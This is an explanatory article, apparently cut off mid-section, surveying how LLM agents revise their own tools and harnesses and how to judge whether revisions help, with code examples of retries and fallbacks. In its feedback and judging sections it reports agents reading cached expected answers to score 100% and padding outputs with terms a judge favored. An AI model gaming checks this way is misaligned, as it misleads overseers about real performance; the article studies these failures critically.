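# How LLM agents revise their own tool-using code, and how to tell whether the revisions make it more reliable

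## What it means for an agent to revise its own tool-using code

A large language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file, query a database or retain information between sessions. Developers therefore surround it with ordinary software that calls the model, checks the reply for a request such as a web search, carries out the request and puts the result into the model's next prompt. The software repeats these steps until the task ends. The programs and services that the model can request are its tools. The surrounding software is the harness, and the model and harness together make an agent. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

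The terms are new, and people use them differently, as Hugging Face notes in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Some say scaffold where others say harness. The most useful sense of harness for what follows is the broad one, everything that isn't the model. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, the smallest about 100 lines long, and divided each into the same seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety controls, the coordination of several agents, and the hooks for extensions.

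Many agents also write their own programs. An agent can write and run a Python script that searches, reads the pages it finds and draws a chart, instead of requesting one search at a time. That script is tool-using code. If the harness saves it, the agent can run it again later and rewrite it when it goes wrong.

In *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrating model splits a task into parts and writes a Python script, called a subagent, for each part. The scripts can use a web search, a page reader, a browser controller and a shell, and they can also call a language model. The orchestrator saves the scripts it judges reusable and edits the code when one fails on a later task.

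Their main example is a subagent that writes README files, the introductory pages of software projects. The unreliable step was working out which folder on disk the request referred to. In run 1 the script was hardcoded for one project, so it was useless for any other. In run 2 it used a language model to extract the path from the request, with a fragile hardcoded fallback if that failed. In run 3 the orchestrator replaced this with a regular expression, a fixed text pattern that extracts the path.

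Zhang and colleagues call the result more robust, which is plausible because a pattern always gives the same answer to the same request, while a model call may not. A hardcoded fallback can also send a script to the wrong folder with no sign that anything failed. But a pattern matches only the phrasings it covers, and a model might handle a sentence that the pattern misses. Determining which version is better would require running both on the same requests, and the demonstration does not include that comparison.

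### Three things an agent can revise

The shortest-lived revisions are to code that serves a single task. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that fixes software issues and starts with little more than shell commands. At each step, it either issues a command or writes a new script to help with the task. A bad script can affect only that task, unless it is kept for later ones.

AgentFactory's subagents remain after the task that produced them ends. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the working state of a run, which normally disappears when the run ends, from changes to the agent's prompts, memory, tools or control logic, which persist. A change to a saved tool therefore affects every later use of that tool, helping if it is a fix and doing harm if it is a mistake.

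An agent can also rewrite the harness, for instance the rule for when to retry a call or when to stop. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that a debugging lesson in the agent's notes helps only if the agent retrieves and follows it, while a check in the harness runs whenever execution reaches it. An edit to the harness can therefore affect many later decisions, including ones where the old behaviour was fine.

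The boundary between a saved tool and the harness is loose, since a harness, broadly defined, includes the agent's tools. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) treats agent-written code as running inside the harness, which still controls what code the agent may execute, keep or reuse. The practical distinction is whether an edit changes one operation that the agent can call or a part of the harness that every task uses.

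An agent that fixes a bug in a customer's website changes the customer's code rather than its own, and it may learn nothing from the repair. Zhou and colleagues count a retained change as an improvement only if reusing it makes the agent do better on later work than it did before the change, under comparable conditions. By that standard, success on the task that prompted a revision isn't evidence that the revision improved the agent.

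### A short history, and one number from it

In the early 1980s, a program called EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, though according to Ren and colleagues it relied heavily on its user to judge the results and remove the bad ones. Work on self-revision with language models began in 2023. Self-Refine had a model criticise and rewrite a single output, Reflexion kept written reflections on failed attempts for the next try, and Voyager saved working programs as skills to reuse in the game Minecraft. By 2025 agents were editing their own codebases. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reported that its agent, SICA, improved from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues.

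The 53% calls for caution because the 50 SWE-Bench tasks behind it also helped choose which versions of the agent to build on. In each round of SICA, the best version so far edited the agent's code, and the new version then ran on a set of benchmarks that included those tasks. Versions were ranked by a weighted score, with half for benchmark performance, a quarter for low cost and a quarter for speed. The SWE-Bench scores also rose unevenly. From the starting version through 15 rounds, they were 17, 14, 17, 22, 38, 30, 37, 33, 27, 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53 and 51 percent.

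With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference between 47% and 53% could easily be luck, and picking the highest of sixteen scores picks up some luck as well. The rise from 17% is far too big for that explanation. What it means is less clear. Robeyns and colleagues say that their five-minute time limit probably held down the starting score, and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing and lower cost. Some of the improvement, then, was an agent learning to finish in time. (The run cost about $7,000.)

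### What a token count leaves out

SICA's evaluation reports a success rate, though a debatable one, while AgentFactory's main evaluation counts tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Zhang and colleagues wrote 15 tasks and 15 close variants. For example, a chart of Bitcoin prices becomes one of Ethereum prices, Tetris becomes Snake, and a 4 PM meeting moves to 7 PM. They compared AgentFactory with an agent that solves every task from scratch and with one that saves written lessons instead of code, measuring average output tokens per task for two Claude models.

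| Method | Opus 4.6, first batch | Opus 4.6, second batch | Sonnet 4.6, first batch | Sonnet 4.6, second batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | 8,298 | 7,022 | 6,893 | 7,029 |
| Written lessons | 8,608 | 6,210 | 8,163 | 8,223 |
| AgentFactory | 4,324 | 2,971 | 9,199 | 3,862 |

On the second batch, where saved subagents were available from the start, AgentFactory with Opus 4.6 used 58% fewer tokens than the agent working from scratch. With Sonnet 4.6, AgentFactory used a third more tokens than the from-scratch agent on the first batch, while it was still building subagents, and saved tokens only afterward. This is decent evidence that saved code reduces the orchestrating model's work on tasks that closely resemble old ones.

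The count doesn't show how many tokens the whole system uses, because it excludes those that subagents use in their own model calls. If a saved script relies on calls to a model, some of the work has moved into calls that aren't counted.

The table provides even less evidence about whether the answers were right. Zhang and colleagues state that all tasks finished without runtime errors, but a script can finish cleanly and still plot the wrong price series. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's announcement that it has booked a flight from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. AgentFactory's evaluation doesn't score outcomes in this sense or measure how often a subagent succeeds on repeated runs. But Zhang and colleagues published AgentFactory as a system demonstration, which mostly has to show that the system works at all.

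Other evaluations report token use separately from success. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of changes to a coding harness, reports token use and the share of tasks where the agent's patch passes all the repository's tests, averaging each over two runs per task. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, also reports both success rates and token counts. Its three agents that used the fewest tokens succeeded on 85% to 95% of tasks, so an agent can use few tokens and still succeed often, but evaluators have to measure both to know whether it does.

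### Reliability is more than one success

Tool-using code is reliable if it gets the same correct result on repeated runs, even when the input changes in harmless ways or a tool fails. One successful run shows only that the code can work, not that it is reliable. Reliable code also reports when it can't get a result.

Repeated runs matter because agents are partly random. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, model a coding agent as a random function of its prompt and data, with the randomness coming from the model's replies and possibly from the tools' outputs. The chance that an agent succeeds on all of k runs is usually called pass^k, and the chance that it succeeds on at least one of them is called pass@k. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³), but about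 a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Someone who wants a saved script to work every morning should care about pass^k.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned the broader idea into twelve metrics. They took their four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
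- Robustness: whether it keeps working when instructions change their wording, data changes its format, or tools time out and return errors.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules such as a ban on destructive operations, and how bad the damage is.

To measure how consistent outcomes are, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the success rate $\hat{p}$, compute $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, and average the result over tasks. With five runs, a task that succeeds every time scores 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. A task that fails all five times also scores 1, because its outcomes are just as consistent, so the score means little without the success rate.

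Fault robustness is accuracy with injected tool faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. This ratio treats all failures alike, so an agent that reports that the database is down loses as much as one that invents the missing figures. The predictability metrics come closer to rewarding honest failure, since they penalise high confidence in a wrong result. The overall score excludes safety because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

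Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of the 165 research and file-handling tasks in GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

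Models did not improve equally on every dimension. Calibration, the match between confidence and success rate, improved noticeably in recent models. Most models were already close to the maximum score for fault robustness, but rewording an instruction still hurt the performance of many. This is a problem for an agent that revises its code mainly by adding retries and error handlers, because those additions address tool faults, which the models already handled well, rather than their poor consistency from run to run.

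That result does not carry over directly to saved code, because in these tests a model was present at every step and could read an error message and try something else. When a saved script runs without a model, its robustness to faults depends on the error handling written into it. Rabanser and colleagues also used a single harness for each benchmark, and they note that other harnesses could give quite different reliability profiles. Their figures therefore show how little reliability improved with better models, but not how much a better harness could improve it.

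## How to run the revision loop

How much a harness improves depends on how the agent revises it. Most systems use the same loop but implement its steps differently.

| Step | What it needs | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run | The current version, some tasks, a clean environment | Outputs and the final state of the environment |
| Record | Access to every message, tool call and error | A trace of each run, marked pass or fail if a checker exists |
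| Diagnose | Traces of failed runs, preferably with some successful ones | A cause that an edit could remove |
| Propose | The cause, the editable code, notes on earlier attempts | One or more edits |
| Test | The edited version, tasks, a source of feedback | Results to set against the old version's |
| Keep or discard | Those results and an acceptance rule | The next version and a log entry |

The clean environment matters because a failed run can leave files or packages behind, and the next version may then succeed only because of them. Notes on earlier attempts stop the model from proposing a failed fix again.

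### Repairing a single function

*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolMaker, which turns a scientific paper's published code into a function that an agent can call. The user supplies a one-sentence task, a link to the code repository and one example input. An agent installs the repository, and ToolMaker saves a snapshot of the result. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then writes a plan and a first version of the function.

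ToolMaker restores the snapshot, runs the function on the example input and asks the model whether the result is plausible for the task and whether the printed output contains signs of an error. If the model approves, the loop ends. Otherwise, a diagnosing agent inspects the environment as the failed run left it, including any half-finished files. The model rewrites the function and summarises the attempt. ToolMaker then resets the environment and the conversation, keeping only the new code and the summaries of past attempts.

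One task was to train a classifier on pathology slides, which first required extracting numerical features from the images. ToolMaker needed nine rounds of correction to produce a function that did both.

Wölflein and colleagues tested the finished tools on new inputs, with tests that were not used in the loop. Of ToolMaker's 15 tools, 12 passed every test, at an average cost of $0.94 per tool, compared with 3 for the general coding agent OpenHands. The published algorithm stops only when the model approves a run, so the model had apparently approved ToolMaker's three failing tools too. One of these, which predicts which parts of a protein lie close together, failed on a sequence with a masked position. The example input had no masked position. When the researchers added one and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test.

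### Grouping failures before editing

ToolMaker works from one example at a time, while *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a batch of failed runs. The runs come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where a program checks the final state of the machine. For each failed run, the system records what the checker rejected, which agent behaviour contributed to the failure, and how it contributed. It groups runs together only if all three match. Two timeouts therefore go into different groups if one agent kept repeating a broken command and the other never stopped reading files.

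The model that runs the tasks also proposes the edits. It receives the groups of failures, the parts of the harness it may change, a record of behaviour worth preserving, and summaries of earlier edits. Each proposal must address one cause and change as little as possible. The edited harness then runs on two sets of tasks, called held-in and held-out. If $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ are the changes in the number of passes on each, Self-Harness accepts the edit when

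$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \quad \Delta_{\text{ho}} \ge 0, \quad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{ho}}) > 0.$$

If several edits qualify in the same round, the system merges them and adopts the merged version without applying the rule to it. Two edits that work separately could therefore interfere with each other.

| Model | Held-in, before | Held-in, after | "Held-out", before | "Held-out", after |
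| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% | 50.0% | 40.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% | 57.0% | 42.9% | 57.1% |

The proposing model never saw the "held-out" tasks, hence the name, but the acceptance rule used their scores in every round to decide which edits to keep. The final scores on those tasks therefore probably include some luck from selection, as with SICA's 53%. The rule is also the main reason scores did not fall on either set.

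The sample is also small. The percentages match 21 tasks with two attempts each, so MiniMax went from 17 to 26 successes out of 42, and the other two models gained six each. The starting Qwen harness has two different overall scores, 18.0% when the two sets are combined and 20.3% in the plot of its revision history. It was probably run twice, and the gap is ordinary variation between runs.

Some of the improvement is likely real. All three models gained on both sets, and the traces show plausible reasons. On one task, the MiniMax agent kept exploring a dataset until time ran out under the old harness, but under the new one it wrote the answer file and read it back. Measuring the size of the gain, however, would require a third set of tasks that was not used to propose revisions or to decide which ones to accept.

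### Revising the whole harness

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent edit the harness, meaning everything around a fixed model, GPT-5.4. Their system, AHE, keeps each type of component, such as the system prompt, tools, long-term memory and middleware, in separate files. Middleware is code that runs around the agent's steps, for instance to force a check before the agent finishes. The starting harness has one tool, a shell.

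In each round the agent attempts all 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks twice. A debugging agent condenses the traces into a report on each task and an overview. An editing agent then changes the files and writes a manifest that lists, for each edit, the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break. The editing agent cannot write to the checker or the model settings, where it could raise the score without improving the harness.

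AHE adopts edits before testing them. The next round's run shows whether their predicted effects occurred, and the system reverts edits that didn't work. This avoids a separate test, because the same run also supplies the evidence for the next edits. However, a bad edit stays active for a round, mixed in with the others.

The predictions are supposed to help separate those effects, but they do so only for repairs. Of the tasks the agent expected to fix, 33.7% were fixed, about five times the rate for random guesses. It predicted only 11.1% of the tasks that broke, about twice the random rate. An agent's explanation of an edit is therefore some evidence of what the edit will fix, but very little evidence that it won't break other tasks.

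Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. Lin and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to find failures and choose the best version, so the 77.0% was measured on the tasks the harness was fitted to. To find where the gain came from, they tested the evolved components one at a time in the starting harness.

| Harness | Success rate | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
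| Starting harness | 69.7% | |
| With evolved memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| With evolved tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| With evolved middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| With evolved system prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| Full AHE harness | 77.0% | +7.3 |

Tools, middleware and memory each improved results on their own, while the system prompt alone made them worse. But the differences for middleware and the system prompt were only two tasks out of 89, so a repeat run could easily erase them. The prompt also evolved alongside the other components and depends on them, so its poor result when tested alone doesn't show that editing prompts is pointless.

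The three positive changes add up to 11.1 points, more than the full harness gained. On the 30 hard tasks, memory alone reached 63.3% and the full harness reached 53.3%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overlap between components, several of which prompt the agent to verify its work, so the repeated checks use up its turns.

### What each kind of feedback misses

A loop can repair only the failures that its feedback reveals.

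| Feedback | What it reveals | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime errors | Crashes, timeouts, missing packages | Wrong results from code that ran cleanly |
| Tests | Violations of conditions that somebody wrote down | Everything else, including untried inputs |
| Labelled answers | Wrong results on the labelled cases | Errors in the labels, and answers the agent copied |
| The model's own judgement | Implausible results, without tests or labels | Plausible mistakes, and whatever the model misjudges |

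If crashes are the only feedback, the loop will produce code that doesn't crash. Often the easiest way to stop a crash is to catch the exception and return a default value, which leaves the loop with no feedback to act on.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a similar case from loops that revised prompts for contract review and code assessment. One loop was revising the prompt for a model that rated code from 1 to 5, to make its ratings match reference ratings. An edit replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the model's replies no longer contained any ratings. The harness caught the parsing errors and filled in a 3 each time. The constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the model's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the broken prompt. The loop would have rejected the edit if the harness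 had crashed instead.

Labelled answers help catch wrong results if the labels are right. In another of Wahi's loops, a data-loading bug marked some faulty contracts as compliant. When the agent correctly flagged missing tax clauses, the loop counted this as an error, and the next edit deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

Labels can also leak to the agents being tested. Agents with file access found cached results that contained the expected answers, and scored 100% on 47 cases. In a clean environment without tools, the score was 68.1%. Wahi noticed the leak because one of the cases was malformed, and an agent could not have passed it without seeing the expected answer. Wahi now includes such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

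Model judgement needs no labels, but it can mistake code that hides errors for code that handles them well. Wahi's judge gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained hardcoded credentials and silently discarded every parsing error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. This matters for tool-using code because an agent that adds the same kind of error handler could get the same approval.

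### Choosing an acceptance rule

The loosest rule is to accept every edit. ELITE, a system described in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), comes close to this. In each round, a model separately writes seven improvements to its own harness, reads the resulting code and combines the compatible parts into one new version. ELITE accepts that version without running any benchmark tasks, provided it compiles, has the required interfaces and passes a brief trial of its main functions.

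On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software issues, ELITE's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, averaged over three runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which choose among versions by running them on tasks, reached 86.7% and 88.3%. Their scores are inflated because they used the same 60 tasks for selection, whereas ELITE did not use them for that purpose. Without the basic checks, ELITE ended at 59.4%, slightly below its starting point.

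A capable model can improve a harness considerably by reading code, as long as a check removes the versions that don't work at all. That check can't detect a version that runs but solves fewer tasks. In a run that Ren and colleagues scored afterwards, performance fell after two of the five accepted updates.

A no-regression rule is meant to address that problem. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a strict version that rejects an edit if any previously solved task regresses under pass@2. Since pass@2 requires only one success in two attempts, a task that used to succeed every time and now succeeds half the time still has a 75% chance of passing. The rule can therefore miss a loss of reliability. In one HarnessX run, five similar edits passed while small harms built up unnoticed, and the sixth brought a visible drop of 14.0%.

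The most common rule is to keep an edit if the average score rises. An edit that fixes eleven tasks and breaks ten raises the average, so the rule accepts it. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined this rule with agents that revise a document of written instructions, using four models and five benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks that the previous version had solved. Some of these breakages may be chance, because an agent that solves a task half the time will sometimes fail it after solving it, even without an edit.

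Chance also produces false improvements. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small Qwen models that revised their own prompts, with the same 40 maths problems reused in every round and no large improvement available. Runs that kept every edit that raised the score accepted 13 to 21 edits each, but 72% to 100% of those edits brought no gain on 120 fresh problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, though the largest lost none. The argument also applies to loops that revise code, because it depends only on noisy scores and repeated selection, and those loops have both.

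SAGE and PACE both respond by looking at individual tasks. Let $w$ be the number of tasks that only the new version solves, and $\ell$ the number that only the old version solves. If neither version is better, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one, and the probability of at least $w$ wins is

$$p = \sum_{i=w}^{w+\ell} \binom{w+\ell}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{w+\ell}.$$

Five wins and three losses give $p = 0.36$, which is almost no evidence of improvement, while eight wins and no losses give $p = 0.004$. SAGE can also weight losses more heavily than wins, and it caps the share of solved tasks that an edit may break. Final scores averaged 8.7 points higher with SAGE than with the common rule. Task-by-task comparison without a significance test accounted for 6.2 of those points.

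PACE applies the same comparison as a running bet. Its evidence score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 after each win and by 0.5 after each loss. PACE accepts the edit if the score reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins with one loss. The chance of accepting any one useless edit is at most 5%, no matter when the test stops. Over a hundred useless edits, PACE could still accept up to five on average.

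These rules reject some real improvements. With the formula above and a 5% threshold, an edit with no losses needs at least five wins to pass. On Self-Harness's 21 "held-out" tasks, that means raising the success rate by 24 percentage points. With so few tasks, a loop will either accept some edits that only seem to help because of noise or reject most small improvements, and only more tasks or more repeated runs will change that.

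The validation tasks also have to resemble the work the agent will eventually do. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) therefore draws them from the tasks users bring, and defines an improvement as higher expected reward on those tasks.

### Models as gatekeepers

A loop can also use a model to judge whether the new version's output is better. In one of Wahi's contract-review loops, the judge compared the agent's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's, and it strongly favored certain stock terms. After edits to its prompt, the agent opened every explanation with a preamble full of those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding actual defects did not change.

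Rewriting the judge's instructions didn't make the judge much more reliable. In the code-rating loop, four rounds of revised instructions brought no lasting gain in agreement with the reference ratings. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. These figures come from a field report based on single runs, and a model produced most of the reference ratings, so the precise values deserve little weight. However, the rise from 23.1% to 80.0% is too large to be explained by such noise.

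Judging edits by reading them can also miss harmful ones. Wahi's loops made about fifty revisions, and deterministic checks rejected or reversed 13. Six of those had the judge's approval but lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Models can still be useful for choosing among versions. In a variant of ELITE, a model read the seven candidate versions and picked one, and the final agent solved 83.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. Choosing by test scores instead reached 91.7%, but the evaluation tasks included the ones used to choose the version, and each variant ran only once.

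A safer arrangement lets the judge veto an edit but not approve one alone. The judge can still block a good edit, but its approval isn't enough to get a bad one adopted. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a separate model checks whether an edit has copied failed questions and their answers into the harness, and the system limits how many examples an edit may add. An edit that passes must then clear a performance test. Wahi's system likewise lets a failed mechanical check overrule the judge's approval.

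### When each test is expensive

Testing uses most of the compute in many loops. For one round on a hundred contracts, Wahi counted about 15,000 tokens for diagnosing, drafting and judging an edit, and about 45 million for running the agent on the contracts. It makes sense to check first that the code parses, that its output still has the required format, and that it uses only permitted tools, since these checks take little compute. A model can then look for leaked answers, and only edits that pass all these checks need a full run.

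Ending a comparison once there is enough evidence saves more evaluations. PACE does this, and in one experiment it used 1,712 problem evaluations, compared with 2,080 for the common rule.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, try to predict which edits are worth running. They first tested 96 edits to a coding agent, each four times on 16 tasks. They then used the results to fit a linear formula that predicts the agent's success rate after an edit from its success rate before the edit and eight numbers derived from the edit's text. In each later round, the model proposed eight edits and the system ran only the one with the highest predicted success rate.

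They compared this with the selection method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses an existing version to build on using test results for that version and its descendants. That method cannot distinguish between edits that haven't run yet. Both methods had the same number of test runs, and the final scores came from tasks that were not used for fitting or selection.

On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the predictor's agents averaged 87.0% with GPT-4o over twelve runs, and the Huxley-Gödel method's agents averaged 85.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the true difference could be zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages were 86.6% and 86.5%. On Polyglot, another programming benchmark, the predictor's agents led by 2.7 points with GPT-4o and by 1.2 with Claude.

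The predictor ranked edits only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34 in cross-validation, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Fitting it took 96 trial edits, which used 6,144 of the 8,496 test runs on HumanEval+. Darzi and colleagues show that an edit's text contains some information about its value before anyone runs it, but a loop that will test only twenty or thirty edits in total can't run 96 trial edits first.

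## What the revisions add to the code

Agents that revise their tool-using code mostly add features familiar to human programmers, such as a retry, an input check or a backup source. Each addition deals with a particular kind of failure but has a drawback. The example below adds them one at a time to an invented tool that looks up an exchange rate.

```python
def fetch(base, quote, start, end):
    reply = requests.get(RATES_URL, params={
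        "base": base, "quote": quote, "start": start, "end": end})
    return reply.json()["rates"]            # such as {"2026-12-04": 1.10}

def get_rate(base, quote, day):             # version 1
    return fetch(base, quote, day, day)[day]
```

This plain call works as long as the service answers and has a rate for that exact day.

### Timeouts and retries

Requests, the Python library that makes the call, sets no time limit by default. If the service accepts the connection but never replies, version 1 hangs, and the agent gets no error message to work from. Version 2 limits the wait to five seconds and tries once more.

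```python
def fetch(base, quote, start, end):         # version 2
    params = {"base": base, "quote": quote, "start": start, "end": end}
    for attempt in (1, 2):
        try:
            reply = requests.get(RATES_URL, params=params, timeout=5)
            reply.raise_for_status()
            return reply.json()["rates"]
        except (requests.Timeout, requests.ConnectionError):
            if attempt == 2:
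                raise
            time.sleep(1)
```

The code retries only after a timeout or a failed connection. If the service rejects the request, `raise_for_status` raises a different error, which goes straight to the caller. A retry helps only when the cause can disappear between attempts, and a misspelled currency code will still be misspelled a second later. (Some rejections, such as status 503, do signal temporary trouble, and a fuller version would retry those too.)

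The main drawback of retrying is that the caller now waits about eleven seconds for the error when the service is down. Retries also add load to a service that may already be overloaded, so programmers often make each pause longer than the last and randomise its length. An extra attempt helps more when the failures are more independent of each other.

### Input validation

Version 2 still sends its inputs to the service without checking them. If a model writes 4 December as "04/12/2026", one service may reject it, while another may read it as 12 April and return a valid rate for the wrong day. Version 3 checks the currency codes and the date before it calls a service.

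```python
def check(base, quote, day):                # version 3 runs this first
    for code in (base, quote):
        if code not in CODES:
            raise ValueError(f"unknown currency {code!r}: use a code such as EUR")
    wanted = date.fromisoformat(day)        # rejects "04/12/2026"
    if wanted > date.today():
        raise ValueError(f"no rate exists yet for {day}")
    return wanted
```

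The error message matters as much as the check, because a model that receives "use a code such as EUR" can correct its request and call again. A script that runs overnight without a model stops at the error, which is still better than returning the wrong day's rate.

Validation takes almost no computing time, but somebody has to keep the rules up to date. A tool that checks against a list of currency codes from 2024 would reject requests for XCG, the Caribbean guilder, which Curaçao and Sint Maarten introduced in March 2025, even if the service could have answered them.

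Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe WALT, a system that revises its input checks as well as its code. WALT explores a website and turns functions such as search and sort into tools that an agent can call. A browser agent operates the function. A second agent then converts the recorded actions into a script and writes a schema, a formal description of the inputs that the script accepts. For example, the options of a dropdown menu become a fixed list of permitted values. WALT runs the tool on test inputs and corrects the schema if a test fails because the schema lacks an option or requires a field that the site treats as optional. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that the schema can still lack rare values.

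On 234 tasks on a classified-ads site, the discovered tools raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 57.5% to 61.5% and cut its average number of steps from 8.9 to 6.5. The reduction in steps is the clearer result, because a gain of four percentage points is only about nine tasks. The experiment switches whole tools on and off, so it doesn't show how much the schemas contributed.

### Adaptive parameters

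Many services publish exchange rates only on working days. Such a service has no rate for Saturday, 5 December 2026, so version 3 crashes when it looks up that date in the empty result. Version 4 searches earlier dates for a rate.

```python
def get_rate(base, quote, day):             # version 4
    wanted = check(base, quote, day)
    for days_back in (0, 3, 7):
        start = wanted - timedelta(days=days_back)
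        rates = fetch(base, quote, start.isoformat(), wanted.isoformat())
        if rates:
            found = max(rates)              # the latest date in the window
            return {"rate": rates[found], "date": found}
    raise LookupError(f"no {base}/{quote} rate in the week before {day}")
```

Version 4 returns the date along with the rate. Otherwise someone who asked about Saturday would get Friday's rate without knowing it. That hardly matters for a restaurant bill, but it could be an error under a contract that specifies the next working day. The extra field will also break any code that expects `get_rate` to return a bare number.

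Widening a search helps when an empty result means only that the search was too narrow, but it can also produce an answer where none should exist. Croatia replaced the kuna with the euro on 1 January 2023. If asked for a kuna rate on 4 January, version 4 would return the last rate from December as if it were still current. The search can also take up to six calls if every window needs a retry, whereas version 1 made one.

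In Bai, Wang and Zhang (2026), *Knowledge Graphs as Files*, an agent answers questions about a large network of records, such as papers, authors and institutions, by writing Python code to search the files that hold them. If a search finds nothing or raises an error, the agent can loosen a filter or follow a different link. On 710 test questions, GPT-6-Luna ranked a correct answer first 75.2% of the time when it could keep revising and rerunning its code, and 69.0% when it could run Python once.

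That comparison covers more than widened searches, because an agent with several runs can also follow up on what it finds. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, a ready-made search tool returned only 20 of a university's 66 researchers, and the agent never found the paper it needed. A rule like the one in version 4 would not have helped, because it reacts only to empty results.

### Fallback tools

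Retrying doesn't help when an outage lasts all afternoon, so version 5 turns to a second source. Here `latest` is version 4's search loop, except that it takes the source as an extra argument and adds the source's name to the result.

```python
def get_rate(base, quote, day):             # version 5
    wanted = check(base, quote, day)
    try:
        return latest(CENTRAL_BANK, base, quote, wanted)
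    except requests.RequestException as err:
        log.warning("central bank failed: %s", err)
        return latest(MARKET_FEED, base, quote, wanted)
```

The second source helps if it keeps working when the first one fails and if it provides the same quantity. The second condition is easy to overlook. A central bank may publish one reference rate a day, while a market feed gives the current price, so the two will differ slightly. A feed may even quote dollars per euro rather than euros per dollar. Naming the source in the result at least lets the user find out why a figure looks odd.

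Fallbacks also need maintenance, because the second service has its own data format, access key and changes to keep up with. A fallback seldom runs, so a bug in it can go unnoticed until the first outage unless someone tests it by making the first source fail on purpose.

In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) measured how much a specific fallback adds to a plain retry. Their web agent, which uses the 2024 model GPT-4o, attempts a task and several variations of it five times each. A model uses the failed attempts to write checks, such as whether a form shows a one-way ticket after the agent selects one. It uses the successful attempts to write fallback actions for steps that often fail. On later runs, a model applies each check to a screenshot. If a check fails, the agent repeats the step up to three times, following the fallback.

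Liu and colleagues also tested a version that kept the checks and the three retries but removed the fallback actions, so the agent had to think of its own remedy. Across 15 websites, the success rate was 70.1% with the fallbacks and 50.1% without them. The fallbacks helped on 14 sites and made no difference on the other. Without them, agents often repeated their original mistake.

A third version, with a plan of the main steps but no checks or fallbacks, reached 48.6%. Detecting an error and retrying therefore helped very little unless the agent had something different to try. Newer models may be better at finding their own fixes. The scores are somewhat noisy, since the GPT-4o judge that assigned them agreed with a human on only 78% of 45 cases, but this noise is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

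WALT's scripts store alternative ways to locate each button or field, in case the page changes. If a script still fails, a fresh agent tries to complete the step in the browser. The agent can handle changes that nobody foresaw, but using it brings back the cost and unpredictability that the script was supposed to remove.

### Error handlers

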